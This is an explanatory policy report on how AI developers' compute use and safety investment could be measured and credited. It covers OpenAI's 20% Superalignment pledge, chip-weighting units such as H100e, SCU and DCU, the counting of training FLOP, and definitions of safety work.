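# Measuring and crediting compute use and safety investment across AI developers

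## Claims about compute and safety spending, and why they are hard to compare

Building and running a modern AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, whose computing power is called *compute*. Compute is scarce and expensive, so the share a developer gives to safety research is a rough sign of its priorities. The best-known figure that a developer has published came from OpenAI. In July 2023, it set up a team named Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem.

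It looks like a number that an outsider could check. Seeing why it isn't takes a few terms.

### Chips, FLOP and chip-hours

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. *Training* adjusts those numbers by running huge amounts of data through the model. *Inference* is running the trained model, for example to answer a customer's question or write code for the developer's own staff. Both mostly use the same kinds of chip, often graphics processing units (GPUs), so a developer can often move a chip from serving customers to training the next model.

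A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. It measures work, not speed. A *chip-hour* is one AI chip reserved or running for one hour, whatever the chip and however busy it is. The same number of chip-hours can therefore represent very different amounts of computation. For example, a thousand chips reserved for 100 hours make 100,000 chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, they can perform at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. At 40% of peak speed, they perform 1.44 × 10^23. If they sit waiting for data, the total is close to zero, but the developer can still report 100,000 chip-hours. Chips also differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, multiples of one widely used Nvidia chip.

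### What the 20% left open

The phrase "secured to date" fixes the base of OpenAI's 20% promise at July 2023, so chips the company bought later don't increase the amount promised. If its compute grew tenfold afterwards, 20% of the old stock would be 2% of the new one. OpenAI did not define "secured", which could cover only the chips then running, or also capacity under contract but not yet delivered.

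The promise is equally vague about timing. A source familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody ever explained whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Suppose the secured compute supplied 100 million chip-hours a year. Safety would get 80 million chip-hours in total under the first reading and 20 million under the second. It would also get 20 million under the third, but 14 to 17 million of them would arrive in the final year. That would have been an odd way to fund a team whose stated goal was to solve the core technical problems within those four years.

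It is also unclear which work counted toward OpenAI's 2023 commitment. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was never clearly reserved for the team. The company also described the effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models and on harms such as misuse and bias. In August 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported. Altman presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023, but his version omitted the words "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with safety in general. A filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice would easily count under the 2024 wording, but it is doubtful that it would count under the 2023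 wording.

### What happened to the pledge

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. The team drew on an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPU capacity between budget rounds. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Most of them said the shortage worsened after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, but one said it had been a problem from the start. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, publicly supported their main point when he resigned, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

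Even if all of this is true, it does not show whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company had said that other teams would contribute. The evidence that the Superalignment team got far less than 20% is fairly strong, but Kahn's sources did not establish how much the whole company spent on aligning superintelligence.

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five US senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment and what steps it was taking (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked for the actual percentage going to safety research only if the answer was no. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Because the answer was yes, the senators' question did not require OpenAI to disclose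 the percentage.

### Later figures, with other denominators

Later figures are hard to compare with the pledge or with one another. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers publish how they allocate compute, as one of three metrics. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That estimate covers only one week and excludes the chips that serve customers.

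OpenAI said its new safety monitoring uses about 20% extra compute, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure measures the compute added by monitoring models at work, so it is not comparable to the 20% in the 2023 pledge, which was a share of a stock of compute to be set aside for research. When Anthropic described a new safety push in November 2026, part of its evidence was that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That number can't be compared directly with the compute figures because there is no set rate for converting staff time into chip-hours.

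Even with one developer, one week and perfect records, the answer depends on the definition. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of how a developer might divide its compute:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D: research, training and internal model use that make AI systems more capable | 64% |
| R&D with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
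| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the developer then trains on the results | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all of the R&D in the second row is safety work, this developer uses 4% of its total compute for safety, or about 6% of its R&D compute (4 out of 68). Counting the misuse classifiers as safety work raises the share of total compute to 8%, or 8.6% if idle chips are excluded from the total. The developer could honestly report any of these figures, even though the highest is more than twice the lowest.

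### Why the comparison matters now

For years, vague percentages did little harm beyond disappointing the people who believed them. In 2026, people inside and outside the industry began proposing rules that would depend on such numbers.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement described in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, though they disagreed about what those tools should be.

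Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September with an essay calling for common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Altman agreed development should be slower than it could be, and conceded that safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei called for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Applying this rule would require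 someone to decide how much improvement corresponds to a given level of capability.

Several proposals are about compute directly:

- The think tank IFP suggests setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. Once a developer crosses one, incentives would push compute and staff towards serving users, building applications, and research on safety or on society's resilience.
- Dean and Larsen would have developers cut the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D. In their illustration it falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to customers. (The 66% adds the customer service that feeds back into training to the 64% in the table.)
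- The forum writer ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants developers to promise 25% of compute for safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores on which GPT-6 Astra stands at 169. Like the 2023 pledge, this would need a base, a period and a list of qualifying work.

The effect of extra safety compute also depends on where it comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that splits its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking safety compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, whereas taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Two developers could therefore report identical rises in safety compute when only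 one had slowed its capability progress. These timing effects are results of an economic model, but even without the model, readers cannot tell from a safety figure alone what the developer gave up.

### Four questions and two ways of crediting

Here, a *credit* is a recorded unit of verified safety work or unused compute that a developer can set against an obligation. The designers of any scheme that issues or accepts credits have to answer four questions.

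1. How much compute did the developer use? This calls for a unit that survives the difference between an old chip and a new one.
2. What was it for? Much research makes a model both safer and more useful, and somebody has to draw the line.
3. Is the report true? The 2023 pledge had no outside check at all. Dean and Larsen propose one, which they call verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD): regular reports that an outside auditor confirms.
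4. What does the verified amount count for? A thousand chip-hours of safety work might cancel a thousand chip-hours of some obligation, or half that, or nothing.

Developers differ on the first three, and a scheme has to deal with those differences in the fourth. It can do this in two broad ways.

Under a *common standard*, one body converts developers' claims to the same unit before it issues credits. Say that one developer reports 1,000 chip-hours of safety work on old chips, and another reports 1,000 on chips that do twice as much per hour. The body excludes anything that doesn't meet its definition of safety work and measures the rest in old-chip hours. If all the hours qualify, it issues 1,000 credits to the first developer and 2,000 to the second. The credits are then *fungible*, meaning that any one can replace any other at face value, so recipients don't need to ask where a credit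 came from.

With a *discount at point of use*, units differ in the same ways as the claims behind them, and a registry records who issued, holds and has used each one. The discount applies when a developer submits units to an accepting body, which is the regulator, treaty body or industry group that decides whether they meet an obligation. For example, if a regulator counts audited work in full and unaudited work at 60%, a developer that submits 1,000 unaudited units meets 600 units of its obligation, and would need to submit about 1,667 to meet 1,000. Another accepting body, with better information about that developer, could count the same units at 80%. Risk-weighted permits, which count for more or less according to the risk involved, work similarly.

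### Limits and credits

Much of the 2026 debate conflates two policy instruments that can have different effects. A limit on compute use caps an activity. If a rule limited capabilities R&D to 20% of a developer's compute, the developer could comply by serving more customers or switching chips off, without doing any safety work.

A credit for safety work rewards that work without limiting what else a developer does. The clearest example involves money rather than compute. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes a 25% US tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed to Congress. In Haykel's example, a developer with $1 billion in pre-tax income spends $40 million on qualifying research and earns a $10 million credit. The developer must spend more on such research than it did the year before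 and publish the findings, but it could double its spending on capabilities in the same year and still receive the credit.

The case also shows that the fourth question is hard to answer even when the unit is the dollar. Haykel treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which saves $2.1 million at the 21% federal corporate rate. An ordinary tax credit is subtracted from the tax bill itself and would save the full $10 million.

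The two instruments can also work together: a developer that exceeds its limit must hand over credits to cover the excess. This assumes that some amount of safety work makes up for some amount of extra capabilities R&D, which is a much stronger claim than that both can be measured.

No crediting scheme of either kind appears to be operating for AI developers as of December 2026. The tax credit and VCAD are proposals. Anthropic has disclosed its September figures, but they are the company's own estimates, and the safety share covers a single week.

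## Units for compute, and why one chip-hour does not equal another

A developer that runs several generations of chip can't state what share of its compute goes to safety until it chooses a common unit for measuring their use. The unit could be operations performed, hours run, capacity in H100-equivalents, energy used or cost. Developers may rank differently depending on the unit, so the designers of a crediting scheme have to choose one before they issue credits.

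### Five candidate units

Operations performed, counted in FLOP, come closest to "computation" in the everyday sense. But chips are often busy with something other than arithmetic. A chip generating text spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, and it can be fully occupied while performing less than 1% of the operations it is capable of. Counting FLOP therefore makes inference look small beside training. Much safety research consists of running models to test or monitor them, so a FLOP count would tend to understate it.

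Chip-hours are easier to collect, because the software that assigns jobs to chips already logs them. But they count an hour on a powerful chip the same as an hour on a weaker one. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The computing power of those shipments doubled because the mix shifted towards more powerful chips, so counting chips would have understated the growth.

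H100-equivalents (H100e) are meant to make different chips comparable. The research organisation Epoch AI takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies the result by the number of chips. ("Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Vendors also quote higher speeds that rely on skipping zeros.) In the example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. H100e measure capacity, and multiplying them by time gives an amount of compute in H100e-hours.

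Two reports in H100e may not agree exactly, because they can define the unit differently. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines it by "processing performance", while Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. Epoch AI considers this choice unimportant in most cases, since a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the numbers it processes are half as long. Whether a report counts the compute a developer owns or the compute it uses matters more, because developers rent many of the chips they run. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* separates the two. A scheme about what developers do with compute needs the figure for compute used.

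Energy use can be metered, but the reading depends heavily on where the meter sits. Epoch AI estimates power from each chip's rated maximum draw, and notes that a whole data centre typically draws about twice the total for its chips. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shanghai site with ten servers, which it rates at 59.5 units on a scale that uses the H100 as its reference. The site's power supply was designed for 180 kilowatts, or 3.0 per unit, but the servers drew about 54.5 kilowatts, or 0.9 per unit.

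Chips also differ in how much work they do per kilowatt. In August 2026 OpenAI published benchmarks for Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that it delivered 1.5 to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, but that the GB300 still delivered 20–25% more per chip package. The ranking therefore depends on whether compute is measured in energy or chip-hours. OpenAI produced these figures itself and chose a comparison that suits it. Even so, they suggest that under an energy-based scheme, a developer that moved its safety work to a more efficient chip would appear to be doing less of it.

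Money is the only one of the five units that can measure staff as well as compute, which would help with claims like Anthropic's 100 additional employees. But developers pay very different prices for similar computation. For chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI puts performance per dollar at 1.00 for Nvidia's H100 and H200, 2.33 for its GB300 and 5.88 for Google's TPU v6e. Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI uses the price that outside customers pay for Nvidia chips, but the price that Google pays its suppliers for TPUs. If two labs did identical safety research, one on its own chips and the other on Nvidia's, the second could report several times the spending. Rental prices for the same hardware can also change between quarters.

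### Adding up different chips

All five units are versions of one sum. Let h_i be the hours a developer ran chips of type i, and w_i the weight of an hour on that type. Then

total compute = Σ w_i × h_i

where the sum runs over every type of chip in the fleet. Setting every weight to 1 gives plain chip-hours. Using the ratio of peak 8-bit speeds to the H100's gives H100e-hours. With kilowatts per chip as the weight, the total is energy, and with the rental price it is money. If the weight is the number of operations the chip actually performs in an hour, the total is FLOP. Choosing a unit for compute therefore means choosing a list of weights.

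Safety's measured share of compute can depend heavily on how chips are weighted. Suppose a developer uses 1 million chip-hours for safety work on old chips and 4 million for capabilities work on new ones. Unweighted, safety's share is 20%. If each new chip counts as 2.5 old ones, the capabilities work becomes 10 million old-chip hours, and safety's share falls to 1 in 11, or about 9%. A weight of 2.5 is realistic, since the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 2.5 each.

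The unweighted share is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the developer moves the same safety work to new chips, where it takes 0.4 million hours, and gives the old chips to the capabilities team. The fleet still runs 5 million hours, so safety's reported share drops from 20% to 8%. The weighted share is 9% in both cases. A developer reporting unweighted chip-hours would thus have a reason to keep its safety researchers on its oldest hardware.

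If a developer uses only one type of chip, it can report safety compute as a share of total compute without deciding how much a chip-hour should count. The share is (w × safety hours) ÷ (w × all hours), where w is the weight given to each chip-hour, and w cancels. In a mixed fleet, different chips have different weights, which don't cancel unless safety work runs on the same mix of chips as everything else. A developer has little reason to arrange that, since its largest training runs need the newest chips and smaller experiments can use the rest.

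Even for developers with uniform fleets, only the shares escape. Credits are amounts, so they need weights in any case.

### The H20: one chip, two weights

Weights would be a minor nuisance if everyone could agree on them. Nvidia's H20 is a good test. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market at a time when US export rules restricted arithmetic speed much more tightly than memory. The company therefore cut the arithmetic and kept the memory fast. These are Nvidia's specifications for the H20 and for the standard server version of the H100:

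| | H100 | H20 | Weight of an H20 (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak dense 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth (data read per second) | 3.35 terabytes | 4.0 terabytes | 1.19 |
| Memory capacity | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes | 1.20 |

A million H20 hours equal 150,000 H100 hours when weighted by arithmetic throughput, but 1.19 million when weighted by memory bandwidth. The choice of measure changes the result by a factor of eight and reverses which chip ranks higher.

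Both weights are right for some kind of work. To generate a *token*, a word or piece of a word, a language model has to use all of its active parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. If a model with 31 billion parameters at one byte each serves a single user, the chip reads 31 gigabytes from memory for every token and performs about 62 billion operations, two per parameter. An H100 can read that much about 108 times a second, so it can generate about 108 tokens a second. This takes about 6.7 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of the chip's peak. The unused capacity doesn't help this user, and an H20, which has faster memory, would reach about 129 tokens a second.

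In training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens at once, so it reads each parameter once and uses it thousands of times. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, and the H20 falls far behind. Arithmetic speed also matters more when a chip serves many users together, because it reads the parameters once for all of them.

Suppose a Chinese developer tests models for safety for a million hours on H20s and trains new ones for a million hours on H100s. Safety testing is 13% of its compute if chips are weighted by arithmetic speed and 54% if they are weighted by memory bandwidth. A scheme limited to American developers would rarely have to count H20s, but it would face milder versions of the same problem. IFP describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, and the two count the same in H100e. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the H200 has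 141 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. That makes it worth 1.43 H100s by bandwidth and 1.76 by memory capacity.

### What else changes the weights

How much computing a chip does in an hour depends partly on the precision of the numbers it uses. A chip can calculate with 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers, and shorter numbers are faster but less exact. SemiAnalysis lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second. At 8 bits it runs at about half that speed, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so one B200 counts as 2.3 H100s. The H100 has no special circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so on work that tolerates 4-bit numbers it still runs at its 8-bit speed, and one B200 counts as 4.5 H100s.

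Memory capacity can matter more than either speed. Nvidia also sells the LP30, a chip from its deal with the start-up Groq, which keeps its data in very fast on-chip memory but has room for only about 500 megabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the 8-bit speed of a rack of 256 as 315,000 trillion operations a second, so one LP30 comes to roughly 0.6 H100e. But it takes about 62 LP30s to hold the 31-billion-parameter model from the example above, which fits on one H100. A developer using LP30s would log dozens of chip-hours, or nearly 40 H100e-hours, for every hour the model is available, even if hardly anyone is using it. In return, the developer gets faster output. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measured the rack at about four times the output rate of the next-fastest public service, though it tested the rack with one request at a time and the rivals under shared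 load.

The links between chips also matter, because large models run on many chips at once and the chips do no arithmetic while they wait to exchange intermediate results. On a server with eight H100s, Li and colleagues measured the efficiency of a standard exchange at 87% for 64-megabyte messages and 93% for 2-gigabyte ones. Losses can be much larger across thousands of chips. In October 2025, NVIDIA claimed that its GB200 system, which links 72 chips so closely that they work almost as one, outperformed the H200 by a factor of 15 on a large reasoning model. Its figure for the B200 on a smaller model was a little over 4 per chip. These figures don't isolate the effect of the links, because the models and the systems around the chips both differ, and vendors pick their best cases. Even so, someone could cite either figure in a table of chip weights.

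A crediting scheme could count the hours chips were available, the hours they were used, or the arithmetic they performed. Li and colleagues' Shanghai site, for example, could have delivered at most 42,840 unit-hours in a 720-hour month (59.5 × 720) but billed about 33,000, or 77%. If a safety team writes inefficient code and reaches half the usual utilisation, it gets half the credit under a FLOP count, even though the capabilities team still went without those chips. Chip-hours, weighted by chip type, are therefore the better unit if the scheme is supposed to reflect what a developer gave up. The case for FLOP is stronger for a limit on capabilities R&D, where the concern is how much work gets done.

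Software can change the weights even when the hardware stays the same. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that times how long systems take to train set models, AMD's results improved by about 20% on the same hardware and Nvidia's by 20 to 85%, depending on the model. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* attributes the gains to software tuning. Equal gains would have left the relative weights unchanged, but where Nvidia gained 85% and AMD 20%, an Nvidia chip became worth about 1.5 times as many AMD chips as before. A regulator that updated its weights once a year would therefore use outdated weights for part of the year.

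The weight given to a chip-hour also depends on the task, even for closely related chips. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists results from the inference version of MLPerf, including some for systems with equal numbers of chips. A system with 72 GB300s beat one with 72 GB200s by 19% on the model gpt-oss 120B and by 26% on Llama 3.1 405B. Eight B300s beat eight B200s by 20% on gpt-oss 120B, but were about 1% slower on Qwen3-VL, a model that also handles images. Different companies submitted the two Qwen results, so some of the difference may come from their software. Developers use different software too, so a table of weights would face the same problem.

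Researchers at Edinburgh and Imperial College London reached a similar view when they built a benchmark around realistic tasks, in which models use tools and prompts vary in length. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) quotes them as saying, "The cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same." They publish the trade-offs without naming an overall winner. This is sensible for a buyer, but a crediting scheme needs one number per chip.

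### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI supplemented H100e with a measure designed for inference. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. (This is Jason Li of Epoch AI, not the Li of the Shanghai study.)

The Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as *agents*, carrying out long, multi-step tasks. It assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of context already processed and stored, plus about 1,000 new tokens for the model to handle. The stored context takes up a lot of memory, and the chip has to reread it as it produces new tokens. The chip can read the model's parameters once for several users, but it has to read each user's context separately. This is why chips with large, fast memory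 do so well on this workload.

The results differ sharply from those in H100e. The news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, in Epoch AI's model, one GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200, while its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is far smaller. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300, made up about 50% of the world's peak AI computing power in mid-2026 but about 73% by the index, so an H100e of Blackwell could do about 2.7 times as much agent work as an average H100e of other chips. Google's TPU v7 had about 14% of the total.

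Measured growth also depends on the unit. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the stock of chips sold grew 2.6-fold in 8-bit computing power and 4.6-fold in agentic inference capacity. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6 figure. Processing performance no longer looks like a strong proxy for inference compute when 2026 chips run long agent tasks, though Dean had called it "a strong proxy for inference compute too" in 2025.

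If the new chips in the earlier invented example were GB300s running agents and the old ones were H200s, the weight would be 8 and the safety share 3%. The developer could therefore report 20%, 9% or 3% from the same logs, depending on the weight.

The index describes one workload, so its weights don't suit every use. With a shorter context, for example, memory would matter less. The index also leaves out software quality, and when Epoch AI compared its predictions with real throughput on Kimi K3, a large open model, the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted figure. An error of that size need not change the weights, because they depend only on the ratio between chips. The GB300's weight would still be 8 if the H200 also reached half of its prediction, but it would be 4 if the H200 reached all of it. Checking the GB300 alone doesn't show which weight is right.

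The gap between the two measures may also shrink. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, to have about 2.2 times the inference capacity per chip of the GB300, whereas the GB300 has 8 times that of the H200. The largest discrepancies should disappear as developers retire older chips, but until then most large developers will have both older and newer ones.

One could use H100e for training and the index for inference. Each weight would then clearly represent the number of hours a reference chip would need for the same job. But developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. Generating that text is inference, even when it is done for training, so a developer would have to log the type of task for every job along with the type of chip.

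A simpler safeguard is to publish unweighted chip-hours in a table with a row for each type of chip and a column for each use. Readers could then apply the weights they trust and change them when software or hardware changes. Developers may object that the table would show competitors exactly which chips they own, so an auditor might have to keep it confidential. It would still be much more useful than a single percentage, which nobody can re-weight.

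### Units that markets already use

Some people want to trade or bill compute before perfect weights exist. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced compute futures, contracts that fix a price today for a later date. The futures use a Standardized Compute Unit (SCU). According to Li and colleagues, one SCU is one H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for one hour, and preset coefficients convert hours on other chips to SCUs.

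The unit is thus a weighted chip-hour, and the coefficients are the w_i in the formula. Each contract covers 730 hours, about a month of one chip running around the clock (365 ÷ 12 × 24). The contracts settle in cash against an index of rental prices for the H100 or the B200, so no one delivers any computing. In October 2026 they were still awaiting regulatory approval.

The Chinese company DataCanvas sells computing by the "degree", the everyday Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. One degree of compute, or DCU, is one hour of 16-bit arithmetic at 312 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second), or about 1.12 × 10^18 operations. That speed matches the peak of Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, so a DCU is in effect an A100-hour at full speed. DataCanvas already bills customers in DCUs at computing centres it owns or manages. China's industry ministry picked the unit as an exemplary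 case in 2025, but it remains one company's unit and not a national standard.

An H100 has a peak of about 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits, so at full speed one SCU equals about 3.2 DCU. For any other chip, the conversion rate depends on the chip's preset SCU coefficient, which need not be proportional to its peak speed.

Two developers could both report "1,000 SCU" and mean different things. Li and colleagues found at least five public uses of "SCU" with different meanings. Tianyi Cloud, part of China Telecom, multiplies a chip's computing capacity by its bandwidth and varies the conversion with the task. Another version, for clearing contracts, combines four characteristics of the chip into a weighted score, with the H100 set at 1.00. A third, for valuing chips as loan collateral, also accounts for the mix of workloads, energy use and the losses from linking many chips.

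Li and colleagues then add their own unit, the D-PIN SCU, which corrects for heat, faults and load while the chips are running. They work for a company, KunlunMeta, and their data come from ten servers, so their case for the unit needs independent testing. They calculated weights for several chips from the vendors' datasheets and compared them with their own calibrated weights. The two differed by 10.5% for the H200, by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by about 31% for two Chinese chips, and not all in the same direction. They take this as proof that datasheets are inadequate. They may be right, but they also say that nobody can reproduce the calibrated values from the datasheets, so an outsider can't tell how much of the 74% is due to the datasheet. A crediting scheme would have to choose between datasheet weights, which anyone can check but which may be badly off, and calibrated weights, which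 may be closer to the truth but which someone has to take on trust.

### Rules for counting training FLOP

Regulators have already chosen FLOP as the unit for measuring a single model's training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. Using FLOP avoids the need to weight chip-hours by chip type, since an operation counts the same on any chip, but it requires rules about which operations to count.

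The most detailed proposal is in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of a deployed model, unless that computation meets clear criteria for exclusion. This stops a developer from shrinking its total by calling part of the training something else. The study is only advisory, and it had little evidence to draw on because the Chinese developer DeepSeek was the only company making reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute.

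Training compute is hard to separate from inference compute when one model helps to train another. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Erben and colleagues use as a case study, learned from games it played against itself. Playing those games was inference, but they supplied all of its training data. Language models now learn in similar ways, and also from text written by other models. Counting only the final adjustment of the parameters would leave out much of the compute used to produce a modern model.

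However, a rule of this kind is a poor fit for safety accounting, because it covers one deployed model at a time. It would count the compute used to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, since that training changes the model's parameters. It would generally exclude testing the finished model for dangerous abilities or studying how it works inside, since this work usually changes nothing in the model. It would also exclude failed experiments and abandoned models, which can take up a large part of a developer's research compute. Adding up the training totals of a developer's models would therefore give neither its safety compute nor its compute for capabilities R&D.

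There are two ways to estimate the total compute used to train a model. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. The parameter-based method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by about 6, because training most language models takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters and 4.17 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.17 × 10^12) = 10^25 FLOP. On H100s working at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that takes about 7 million chip-hours. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates to check what developers declare.

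*Recomputation* can make the check fail for an innocent reason. Training handles each batch of data in two passes. The forward pass produces the model's output and takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4. It needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them all takes an enormous amount of memory. Developers often discard most of them and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them, so the chips do more work to produce the same model.

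Repeating the whole forward pass once adds 2 operations to the 6 in the parameter-based formula, so the chips perform a third more operations than the formula gives. Some developers discard and recalculate some results more than once to save still more memory. If the repeats add up to one and a half forward passes, the total rises to 9 operations, and a developer can declare 10^25 FLOP when its chips have performed 1.5 × 10^25.

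For the same 7 million chip-hours, the hardware-based method can give 10^25 or 1.5 × 10^25 operations, depending on how "utilisation" is defined. Utilisation is 40% if it covers only the operations the model needed, which gives the lower figure, and 60% if it covers everything the chips did, which gives the higher one. Engineers commonly use both definitions, so a form that doesn't define the term will collect a mixture of the two.

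The difference matters most near a threshold. A developer's training run could be under the EU's threshold at 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP without recomputation, but over it at 1.2 × 10^25 with recomputation included. The phrase "directly contributes to updating the parameters" doesn't settle which count to use. The repeated operations feed into the update, but they only restore numbers that the chips had already produced, so a rule has to address recomputation explicitly.

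For credits, excluding recomputation seems better, because including it would reward safety teams for being short of memory. It matters more that the same rule applies to both limits and credits. A developer near a limit on capabilities R&D would want to leave recomputation out, but would want to include it when claiming credit for safety training. With the heavier form of recomputation, a developer free to choose the rule for each count could inflate its safety work by half relative to its capabilities work without misreporting any operations.

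## What counts as an investment in safety

A developer can log every chip-hour correctly and still overstate its safety work, because someone has to decide which hours were for safety. In this report, *safety investment* means the resources a developer puts into finding out how its AI systems could cause harm and into making that harm less likely or less severe. It covers research on future systems and protective measures on current ones. This definition doesn't settle how to measure the amount invested or how to treat work that also makes models more capable.

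### Compute, staff time, money and results

Compute is a natural measure for research that consists mainly of running models. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, describes safety research that needs a lot of compute, either in advance to solve scientific problems or while models are in use, for example to monitor them better. But if credit depended on compute, a researcher who spent six months working out on paper how a training method could go wrong would get almost none. Counting compute also rewards waste. If three runs of a test are enough and a team does ten, it reports more than three times as much safety work.

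Staff time would capture the six months on paper, but not whether the researchers had enough chips, which OpenAI's Superalignment team complained it lacked. Headcounts also become less informative as researchers hand work to AI agents, because a researcher directing fifty agents counts the same as one working alone.

Measuring investment by spending captures staff, chips and other costs such as fees for outside testers. But differences in salaries distort the comparison, as differences in chip prices do. If two developers employ the same number of equally good researchers and one pays them twice as much, that developer appears to invest twice as much.

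Results are closest to what people want, but they are hard to measure. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites studies that found safety benchmark scores correlate strongly with models' general capabilities. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, do no extra safety work and still report a better safety score.

One alternative is to have experts estimate the remaining risk. The AI Futures Project would eventually like several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, to estimate the risk from each developer's operations over a coming period. The government would then cap the weighted average of their estimates. In the group's example, the cap is about a 1% chance of catastrophe per developer per month. With three developers, the total risk over 17 months would be about 40% (1 − 0.99^51), close to the total the group assumes in the example.

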